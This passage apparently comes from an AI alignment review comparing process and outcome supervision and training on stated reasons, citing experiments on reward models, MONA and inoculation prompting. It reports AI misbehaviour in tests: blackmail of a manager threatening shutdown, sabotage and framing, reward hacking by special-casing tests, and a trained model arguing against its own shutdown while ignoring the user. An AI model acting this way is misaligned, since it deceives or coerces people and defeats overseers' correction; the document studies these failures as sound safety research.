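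The advantage did not show up on the harder problems. All the models got between 63% and 68% of them wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision. With 633 problems, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. The step-level reward model had reduced wrong answers by about eight points on GSM8K, but it made no difference on the new problems. It had learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, so the lack of improvement may be due more to the amount of data than to step labels in general. The researchers reported faulty steps only for GSM8K, so the imitating models may still have reasoned better on the new problems without getting more of them right.

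### Fresh exam questions

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 labels, up from fewer than 10,000. Their step-level model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems and clearly beat their answer-level model. The two had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller reward models on identical sets. The models trained on step labels again did better, however many solutions they learned from. But the large step-level model supplied those labels, so human judgement influenced the smaller models only indirectly.

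They then tested the large reward models on questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take, and from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The exams came out after they had assembled the main training data. Each method picked from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Answer-level model | Step-level model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
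| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

This is the best evidence in this section that step-level supervision helps in new conditions. The step-level model did best on all four exams, although the exams differed only modestly from the training conditions and each had few questions. The answer-level model did worse than a majority vote on three of the four.

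Human approval may not have caused the advantage. Lightman and colleagues attribute it to more precise feedback, because a step label shows where the first mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one somewhere. If they are right, labels from an accurate automatic checker would help just as much, even if nobody understood or approved of the solutions.

The labels also capture only part of what endorsement means. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to mark a step as positive if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and brought the solution closer. The labels record people's judgments of correctness. Someone who accepts ten lines of algebra has not examined how the model chose them or agreed that it should tackle other problems the same way.

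Many later step-level reward models use no human labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method that labels steps automatically and another that derives step rewards from outcomes. A common automatic method rates a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. The line about "2 days in a day" could easily pass that test, because the model went on to reach 12. A step-level reward model that performs well is therefore not necessarily evidence that human approval helps.

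### Can outcomes reveal which steps were good?

If step labels help because they carry more information, enough outcome data might make up the difference. This is the question behind *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, which proves that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data under certain assumptions. The method it analyses starts with many attempts at a task, each with only a total reward. It looks for step rewards that add up as closely as possible to the observed totals, then trains a system on these inferred rewards. The error in the estimated average reward of a new way of doing the task is at most about

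H^(3/2) · √( C · ln(|R|/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the data, and |R| is the number of reward rules under consideration. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant factor. If the number of steps doubles, keeping the bound the same takes eight times as many attempts, so "polynomially more" can still mean a lot more.

C measures coverage, or how well the data represent what the new system will do. Each action in each situation has a ratio, which is how often the new system takes it divided by how often it occurs in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. If the new system does something that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

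*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a simple setting that helps show what C means. A system makes a series of two-way choices, and the data come from choosing at random. Suppose there are 20 choices and the best system gets every one right. Each right choice is then twice as common in its behavior as in the data, so C is 2. But its complete sequence of choices occurs only about once in a million random attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Earlier analyses suggested that the rarity of the full sequence might matter, but the theorem shows that C is enough in settings like this.

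This good news mostly doesn't apply to language models, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the situation at each step is defined by everything written so far. If the same 20 choices were words, the situation at the last choice would include the previous 19, and C would be about a million again. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges this when it extends the result to a common method of training language models on preferences.

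The equivalence between outcome and step rewards can also fail for other reasons. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies systems that collect their own data as they learn. It finds that outcome rewards are almost as good as step rewards under a coverage condition, but constructs other problems where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts.

The theorem shows that developers can sometimes work out how each step contributed to a score, but it assumes that the score is the sum of the true step rewards. For learning which steps people approve of, this assumption matters more than the amount of data. A teacher who deducted a mark for "2 days in a day" would produce such a total. An automatic check of the answer gives full marks despite that line, so no amount of data from the check can reveal that people object to it.

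### New rules for familiar tasks

Learning from approved work looked less favourable in an experiment with larger shifts. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes, using an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images.

In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It gave its moves as compass directions such as "northeast" during training, but had to use relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time.

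| Success under the new rule | Starting model | After rewarding outcomes | After further imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are the share of individual moves that were correct. Rewarding outcomes improved performance in all four cases, while imitation worsened it in all four. Even with outcome rewards, the model still failed most of the card problems. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% would be expected if the model kept giving compass directions after it was told in the prompt to stop.

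Every solution the model copied followed the same rule, so the model could learn to ignore the part of the prompt that stated the rule. This resembles CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. More varied examples helped in CoinRun and might also help here. Although the model performed terribly on average, its failure also looks fairly predictable to anyone who knows what it was copying.

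The experiment shows that a model can copy good work without learning what made it good. A person who approves a solution that counts a king as 10 has not approved counting it as 10 when the rules set its value at 13. The experiment doesn't show that rewarding outcomes works better than rewarding approved steps, because no model in the comparison was rewarded for its steps. Imitation also helped at first, since the starting model had already learned from some worked solutions, which made the format of its answers stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

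### Traces from the wrong maze

Imitating reasoning steps might still help a model generalize if those steps teach it a sound method. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, where a computer can check every step.

The models learned from records of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. A\* gives each cell it might explore a score of g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, and explores the cell with the lowest score first. The record lists each cell, with its g and h, when the algorithm adds it as a candidate or finishes with it. Computer scientists understand A\* fully and can prove that it finds the shortest route, so it is a good example of an endorsed method.

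Some models trained on the correct record for each maze. Others trained on records from other mazes, followed by the correct route for the maze at hand. One set of training mazes had no loops. The test mazes included other kinds, such as cave-like layouts with open chambers and circular corridors.

Models trained on the swapped records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and often better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Models trained on correct records did much better than models trained on routes alone, but apparently most of the benefit did not depend on the records being correct. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as thinking, reports that accuracy was high when the records were all correct or all swapped, and dipped when the two were mixed. It suggests models may benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of what the pattern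 means.

These small models started with no knowledge of language, so the records meant nothing to them at first. Training on nonsense might do more harm to a model that already knows what the words in its reasoning usually mean. The training also did not reward individual steps. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that a model trained on an approved method will use it. Even models trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid one and then gave a correct route, which also raises the question of whether a model's written working is the method it uses.

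Further training that rewarded correct routes made the models more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar mazes. It did not consistently make the records of their reasoning more valid, and sometimes made them less valid, so better answers were not a reliable sign of better reasoning.

### Checking steps outside mathematics

A reward model also has to generalize. If it scores steps accurately in algebra but not in medicine, training with its scores could reward bad medical reasoning. Lightman and colleagues' results on physics and chemistry are encouraging, but exam questions in those subjects involve a lot of calculation, so the results may not carry over to subjects less like mathematics.

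In a broader test, *VersaPRM* (2025) uses about 2,000 college-level questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and philosophy, to score six step-level reward models trained on mathematics. It takes the results as evidence that training on mathematics alone is limiting, and proposes training on artificially generated reasoning from many subjects instead. That may widen a reward model's range, but the examples would no longer come from people who have judged the steps themselves.

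In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call it an open question whether process supervision in mathematics carries over to finding errors in medicine, law, language or biology. Mathematical reasoning normally follows clear steps, and its errors are relatively unambiguous. The researchers assembled solutions in five areas, including medicine and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts had checked the reasoning or marked the errors. Such material is fairly scarce outside mathematics. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists several benchmarks of step errors in mathematics, but only one for logic and one that covers a range of subjects such as medicine and biology.

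Recchia and colleagues also point out a difficulty with any method that relies on explicit arguments, using the example of AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a judge. Suppose a system has to predict the next word in a document. It may recognise the most likely word from patterns it can't put into words, while a less likely one is easier to defend. Training it to win the argument could then favour the less accurate answer. The same could happen under process supervision in any field where recognising patterns works better than reasoning in steps, as it sometimes does when an experienced doctor makes a diagnosis.

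### Learning to check steps from answers alone

Developers might not need labelled steps in every subject if training on outcomes also led models to check steps. Uesato and colleagues saw signs of this in 2022. Their reward model, trained on answer labels, agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with the answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. When they trained a language model on the reward model's scores instead of rewarding right answers directly, the share of its right answers with a faulty step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

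*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that rewards a model only for its verdict on the final answer. The model first writes its reasoning and labels each step as valid or not. The paper tests how well models find the first wrong step in a solution, using a score out of 100 that is high only if they also recognise solutions with no errors.

| Model | What its training labels came from | School problems | Hardest problems | Average over four sets |
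|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older 7-billion-parameter model | Lightman and colleagues' human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Older 7-billion-parameter model | Automatic step labels | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Newer 4-billion-parameter model | No extra training | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Newer 4-billion-parameter model | Answers only | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

Training on automatic labels, based on whether a step can lead to the right answer, worked very badly on the hardest problems. Training on human labels worked much better, which gives some support to human judgement, although other differences in training may have contributed. The newer model did better than both after learning from only 3,200 solutions with no step labels, so people don't have to label steps for a model to become good at checking them. The table doesn't show that answers are better training data than human labels, because the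 newer model was better to begin with and reasoned before judging.

The paper also gives a condition for when this should work. It derives a lower limit on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about which steps are valid:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L

U is the model's uncertainty about whether the answer is right before it reasons, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to its error rate afterwards, and L is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which steps were valid. All three are measured in bits. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally likely, so U is 1, and the model's final judgements are wrong 10% of the time, so E is about 0.47. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly settles whether the answer is right, so L is close to 0 and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about which steps are valid. If someone who knew the validity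 of every step could still be only 90% sure of the outcome, L would also be 0.47, and the minimum would fall to 0.06 bits.

This analysis fits the results on tasks where an AI agent uses tools. An agent can fail such a task because it never looked something up, even if every step it took was reasonable. Training on outcomes raised the share of first errors that models found by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average. One model got slightly worse on a question-answering task.

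Even in mathematics, the method can fail without affecting the score used in training. One older model quickly became better at judging final answers, while its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. The paper suggests that the model had found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without locating the error. Recchia and colleagues argue that a judge's correct verdict gives less reason to expect it to generalize if nobody knows whether it found the real flaw. An easy test would be to give a new kind of problem to both this model and one that does find the errors, and compare how they perform.

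Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for rewarding outcomes. Uesato and colleagues note that wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers, whereas manipulating users can make them report more satisfaction. Rewarding outcomes is therefore least likely to produce steps people approve of in the cases where their approval matters most.

### Average accuracy, spread and forecasts

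Nearly all of these results concern average accuracy. Chu et al. and Valmeekam et al. compare success rates before and after a shift, and the theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* concerns average reward. Lightman et al. report the standard deviation across three training runs of their smaller reward models, but only on familiar problems.

The exam results allow a rough comparison of how much each model's scores varied across conditions. The standard deviation over the four exams was 13.8 points for the step-level model and 10.5 for the answer-level model, so the more accurate model varied more, largely because the competition questions were much harder than the others. A simple way to adjust for difficulty is to subtract the majority-vote score from each result. This reverses the order, with standard deviations of 6.2 points for the step-level model and 10.2 for the answer-level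 model. Four small exams aren't enough to show which model is steadier.

None of the studies asked people to predict what a model would do. In the closest experiment, Uesato and colleagues let models decline to answer the 30% of GSM8K problems whose chosen solutions a reward model scored lowest. For the model that had imitated human solutions, this cut the error rate on the remaining problems about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the step-level reward model. For the model rewarded only for right answers, the error rate fell about threefold. The imitating model's mistakes were therefore easier to anticipate, but the predictions came from another model rather than from people, and the problems were similar to those used in training.

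## Does training on approved reasons change how good behaviour carries over?

Rewarding mathematical steps can change both a model's reasoning and its answers. Other experiments keep the final action the same and change only the reasons given for it, or whether the training text presents it as allowed. These changes often affect a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, sometimes greatly. But reasons that nobody would approve of can have the same kind of effect, and a few conflicting examples can cancel it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that reasons matter than that human approval of them matters.

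### Refusals with more of the reasoning

Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional situations where misbehaving would help them reach a goal. In one, a model reads a company's emails, which show that a manager is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can blackmail him or let him go ahead.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training to make it behave better in such situations. Before this training, the model took the misaligned action in 22% of tests, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

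The researchers first had Claude write similar scenarios and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts. An AI judge had checked that the assistant resisted the temptation in every transcript, but the rate fell only to 15%.

Next, the researchers gave the model instructions, such as to oppose deception and admit uncertainty, while it wrote its responses. They again kept only the transcripts with good behaviour, and deleted the instructions before training. The model discussed ethics more in these responses. In one, the agent noted that changing performance data would falsify records, and planned to object openly to an unfair performance measure. Training on the best of these sets cut the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement.

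| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of refusals, more of them | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to distribution shift. In those transcripts a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human permission. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains what the decision depends on, and suggests ways to speed up human approval. Although the assistant never faces a temptation itself, training on these transcripts worked as well as training on 28 times as much text resembling the test. The model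 trained on them also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

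### What the final rewrite changed

The advice transcripts went through several drafts. In the last step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to match that part as closely as possible. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests, barely better than with no further training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

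Almost all of the benefit thus depended on one round of rewriting, even though the model had already been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote the original responses. But the rewrite could have improved the advice, its tone and its thoroughness as well as the reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would need a version that kept the improved advice and removed the explanation.

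The experiment with refusals has a similar problem. Some responses gave reasons even without added instructions. In one, for example, the agent refused to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares smaller and larger amounts of ethical reasoning, and the responses with more reasoning may also have been better in other ways.

Human approval was also indirect, because people had endorsed the principles but not each application of them. People wrote the constitution and the instructions, while AI models wrote, filtered and rewrote the scenarios and responses. When the team filtered transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training, which scores how good a response is, the results were even worse than with the AI judge. The team thinks this model judged behaviour poorly in such scenarios.

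Anthropic tested its own models with its own tests, and the 3% figure comes from the best of several instructions. Picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate the effect, though this probably doesn't explain a fall from 15% to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why some of their techniques work. So the training recipe is partly a merely successful method, even though it is meant to teach a model principles that people endorse.

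### A reason can also strengthen a bad habit

An outside test on much smaller models helps distinguish between some of these possibilities. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as what gift to buy. In some versions of the training data, each response also included a statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box.

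| Training on boxed maths answers | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| Examples with an irrelevant sentence | 62.5% |
| Examples with the stated reason | 94.5% |
| Stated reason, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

The examples are equally consistent with boxing every answer and with boxing only the answers to maths questions, and the sentence specifies which rule applies. The model also tends to act consistently with what it has just written, since starting its response with the sentence made it more likely to use a box.

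The irrelevant sentence said only that the question came from a larger set of problems. Other filler sentences also raised the rate, to at least 21.5%, and the researchers cannot explain why. So if an experiment finds a difference between responses with and without reasons, almost any added text might have had the same effect. Adding irrelevant text of the same length to the refusals would have been a useful control in Anthropic's study.

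De la Fuente and Conmy also trained models to care about animal welfare and, separately, to argue against being shut down. In both cases, responses that gave reasons specific to the trait produced stronger behaviour in new situations than responses that made the same recommendation for ordinary practical reasons. In one test, a model acting as a university help-desk assistant kept recommending that the university not shut it down, although the user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident.

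Training on reasons strengthened a model's habit of arguing for its own survival, which few people would approve of, as well as its concern for animals. Reasons therefore do not seem to have to be good to be effective. Approval may still be valuable for deciding which reasons to teach, because if reasons make behaviour carry over further, the effects of a bad choice will spread further too.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

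If the reasoning in the training text matters, bad reasoning should do harm even when every final answer is good. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) tested this on programming problems. Each problem came with tests for the program to pass, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating it as a special case, which the researchers counted as reward hacking.

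Researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and it wrote them 28% of the time. They discarded those solutions with the help of an AI judge and checked the rest by hand. They then removed the instruction that encouraged cheating and trained the model on the honest solutions and their accompanying reasoning.

The trained model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest solutions with the instruction kept made it cheat less. Training on honest solutions with the instruction removed produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheating solutions with the instruction kept.

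That last comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a model trained with the instruction to cheat left in the text can learn to cheat when told to. The researchers tested the model both with and without the instruction. Training on cheating with the instruction removed produced the most cheating.

The written reasoning offers a likely explanation. The model mentioned the tests in about half of the traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it noticed a test that gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered a workaround, then wrote a correct program. A reviewer who would approve the program alone might object after reading the trace.

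The experiment lacks a control that trains on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the programs would have to carry some trace of the deleted instruction. Models can pass on tendencies to models of the same family through text that looks harmless. To check for this, ariana_azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. This suggests that the reasoning matters, but that training on honest solutions can reduce cheating in a model that often cheats by more than the reasoning increases it.

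The experiment used only 146 solutions and one kind of programming task, along with a multiple-choice version of that task. Its result is more convincing alongside Anthropic's study, which used almost the same procedure. Both teams generated responses under an instruction, kept only those with the desired final action, and trained on them with the instruction removed. Misbehaviour fell after training when the instruction had been to behave ethically, and rose when it had been to pass tests by any means. In both cases something other than the final action carried over, and the written reasoning is the most obvious candidate.

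### The same preferences, different values

Developers can also teach the reasons separately, before the examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. They first trained one copy on documents saying that the assistant preferred certain cheeses because it liked affordable things, and the other on documents saying that it preferred them because it liked American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie.

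The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Both copies were trained on the same cheese conversations, so the difference must have come from the documents. Copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed the values less strongly.

This is the best controlled of these experiments because the examples were identical word for word. It shows that a stated reason can determine which of several rules a model learns from the same behaviour. It doesn't show that approved reasons work better than others, since both sets of documents worked.

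Li and colleagues then used the method to reduce misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary conversations unlike the tests.

| Misaligned actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| After examples with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
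| After documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

When trained only on examples with reasoning traces, but far more of them (up to 80,000), Qwen3-32B did about as well as it did with the documents. Explanations may therefore partly make up for having few examples.

The researchers also tested whether explanations teach more than rules. All the documents covered the same five rules. One set only stated them, another explained the values behind them, and a third added many detailed sub-rules and was as long as the second. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

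This is some evidence that reasons help a model apply a rule as its writers intended. But the sub-rules helped too, so part of the benefit probably comes from describing the desired behaviour in more detail.

### When the taught values fade

Training on documents about good behaviour does not always have this effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well, and another on as many about AIs that behaved badly. Both sets gave the AIs' reasons. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three were then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

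The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, and less on questions from an AI safety textbook. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about bad AIs mostly did as well as the copy that had read about good AIs, and did better on one test. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither, so reading about the topic may have mattered more than what the fictional AIs did. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

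These results are consistent with Li and colleagues, who also found that documents alone did far less than documents followed by examples of good behaviour. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, and its documents described fictional AIs instead of the rules for the model being trained. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution, then trained for harmlessness with reinforcement learning, and found that the benefit lasted. The training that follows the documents seems to matter a great deal.

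*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter based loosely on fairness, and others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, and were then tested on cases where it was not. In a second version, 2% of the training examples favoured the motive that the model's documents had not taught.

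| What the documents taught | Choices matching it, after neutral examples | Choices matching it, after 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The first column confirms the cheese result in a larger model. The second column shows that 164 conflicting examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. This is somewhat reasonable, because only those 164 examples distinguished the two motives. But real training data probably contain some conflicting examples, and developers will not find them all.

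More worryingly, the change was hard to notice in conversation. The charter-trained models showed about the same knowledge and endorsement of the charter with and without the conflicting examples. Anyone who predicted their decisions from what they said would have been right about the models without those examples but badly wrong about the models with them.

The charter also had two rules that never came up in the examples. Documents about the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. In a separate test with an invented programming language, models followed rules that had no examples less often as they trained on examples of other rules.

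These are harder tests than those in *Model Spec Midtraining*. The charter settles some ties by how many times a crew has deferred, a rule nobody could work out from a general commitment to fairness. A model that understands a principle can apply it to a new case only if the principle implies an answer. Baines and colleagues also trained only one model for most conditions, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

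In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when the model then imitated neutral examples, but by only 8% when reinforcement learning rewarded the same decisions. With reasoning traces switched on, models sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. De la Fuente and Conmy found that even harmless later training can erase a value taught with one of Li and colleagues' specifications, although the behaviour lasted longer in models that had read the documents first.

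### Permission to cheat

Some researchers have changed only whether a model is told that an action is allowed. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned reward hacking during training on programming tasks. These models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. When the training prompt described reward hacking as permitted, the models misbehaved less in these other ways, even though the hacks still earned reward.

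Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that learned from examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure computer code. Earlier work had shown that models trained on such code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Models trained with a prompt that made the bad behaviour acceptable passed the standard tests, but they misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the training prompt. Innocent prompts could trigger this, and so could prompts that meant the opposite of the training prompt.

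Permission can therefore restrict where bad behaviour appears without removing it. Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar effect. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples contained insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt told it to format them like code. Inoculation left less hidden misbehaviour when the model trained on its own responses or when the training data included reasoning, but did not eliminate it.

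Developers who see only the standard tests will make large forecast errors, but those familiar with the training data at least know which cues to test.

### Approved methods or an inferred character?

A sentence permitting a hack improves the model's behaviour elsewhere, but it does not turn the hack into an endorsed method. Nobody has examined the hack and concluded that it is a good way to write programs, and developers would still be unhappy to see it in use. These results are therefore not evidence that approved methods generalize better.

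A more natural explanation is that a model infers a character from its training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text is equally likely to have come from a cheat or an obedient assistant. The cheat hacks 90% of the time whatever the rules, while the obedient assistant hacks 10% of the time when it is forbidden and 90% when it is allowed. After one forbidden hack, the chance that the character is a cheat rises from 50% to 90%. After a permitted hack it stays at 50%, because both characters hack equally often when hacking is allowed. Training could have a similar effect without the model calculating anything like this.

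This would explain why training a model on insecure code leads it to praise Nazis. The two acts have no method in common, but the same sort of character might do both. It also fits the cheese experiment, in which the documents described what kind of assistant would have those preferences. And Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its good behaviour were partly tied to a particular character.

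A simpler rival explanation, which does not involve character, is that training changes a model only as much as necessary. Suppose training continues until a model hacks 90% of the time. If the model starts at 10%, training adds 80 percentage points. If a permissive prompt has already raised the rate to 70%, training adds only 20. If half of any change carries over to prompts without the permission, the model ends up hacking on those prompts 50% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second.

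*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) supports this account, finding that the more strongly a prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour remains afterwards. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that the direction of the contrast between the generation and training prompts also matters. Models get worse when responses are generated under a prompt that encourages misbehaviour and that prompt is then removed for training, as with the honest programming solutions, while a suitable contrast in the other direction makes them better.

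The wording of the prompts also counts against an explanation based on approval. A second 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* trained models on insecure code under a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. That prompt expresses no approval, but the models still behaved well under ordinary prompts afterwards. The misbehaviour returned when the models were told that they were evil and, to some degree, when they were told that they write secure code. An evil character would explain the first effect, but the second looks more like an association with the subject of code than an inference about character.

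These explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes. A useful comparison would use prompts that increase hacking equally before training, only some of which give permission. If the prompts that give permission still reduced broader misbehaviour more, the model would have to be responding to the meaning of the permission.

Approval can determine which examples or rewards a model trains on, and it can also be part of the text the model learns from. Most of the effects in these experiments came from the text. A reviewer who rewards a sound step in a proof without saying why affects only the examples or rewards, so these experiments give little reason to expect the same benefit from that kind of supervision.

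A model with a stable character would be easier to predict, since people could ask what someone like that would do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) includes a small test of whether matching behaviour to stated rules has this effect. Training a model to follow its own rules raised the accuracy of predictions about its behaviour from 73.0 to 78.5, even when the predictor had not seen the rules. Training the model's explanations to match its behaviour left the figure at 73.2. A baseline that also trained the behaviour reached 81.5. The paper suggests that the untrained model's rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them pushed it towards a generic, well-behaved default, which is easy to predict without any explanation.

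## Does limiting a system to approved plans prevent failures nobody foresaw?

Overseers can reject a bad plan only if they notice that it is bad. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA, the training method built on Christiano's idea of approval, to work even when overseers don't notice. It is meant to stop a system from learning plans whose steps don't look useful to its overseers, which would exclude many harmful plans that nobody had thought to look for. In small experiments, MONA prevented cheating that ordinary training on the same rewards encouraged. It protects much less when a bad step looks good to the overseer.

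### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. It can be harder to detect, because each action may look innocent and early actions can undermine the checks on later ones.

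Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages multi-step hacks because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow. At step i, it trains the system to choose the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the last step)

where rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later rewards and maximises only

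rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here, the approval signal Aᵢ is the overseer's advance estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The system can still learn long plans this way, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

Suppose an agent can take either a normal step or one that quietly sets up a hack. With invented figures and γ set to 1, the two methods compare them like this:

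| | Normal step | Step that sets up a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Later reward | 1 | 2 |
| Total under ordinary training, with approval included | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Total under MONA | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The overseer here suspects nothing and rates the second step slightly lower only because it seems less useful. Ordinary training reinforces the hack anyway, because the later reward outweighs the difference in approval. MONA doesn't credit the later reward to the step that made it possible.

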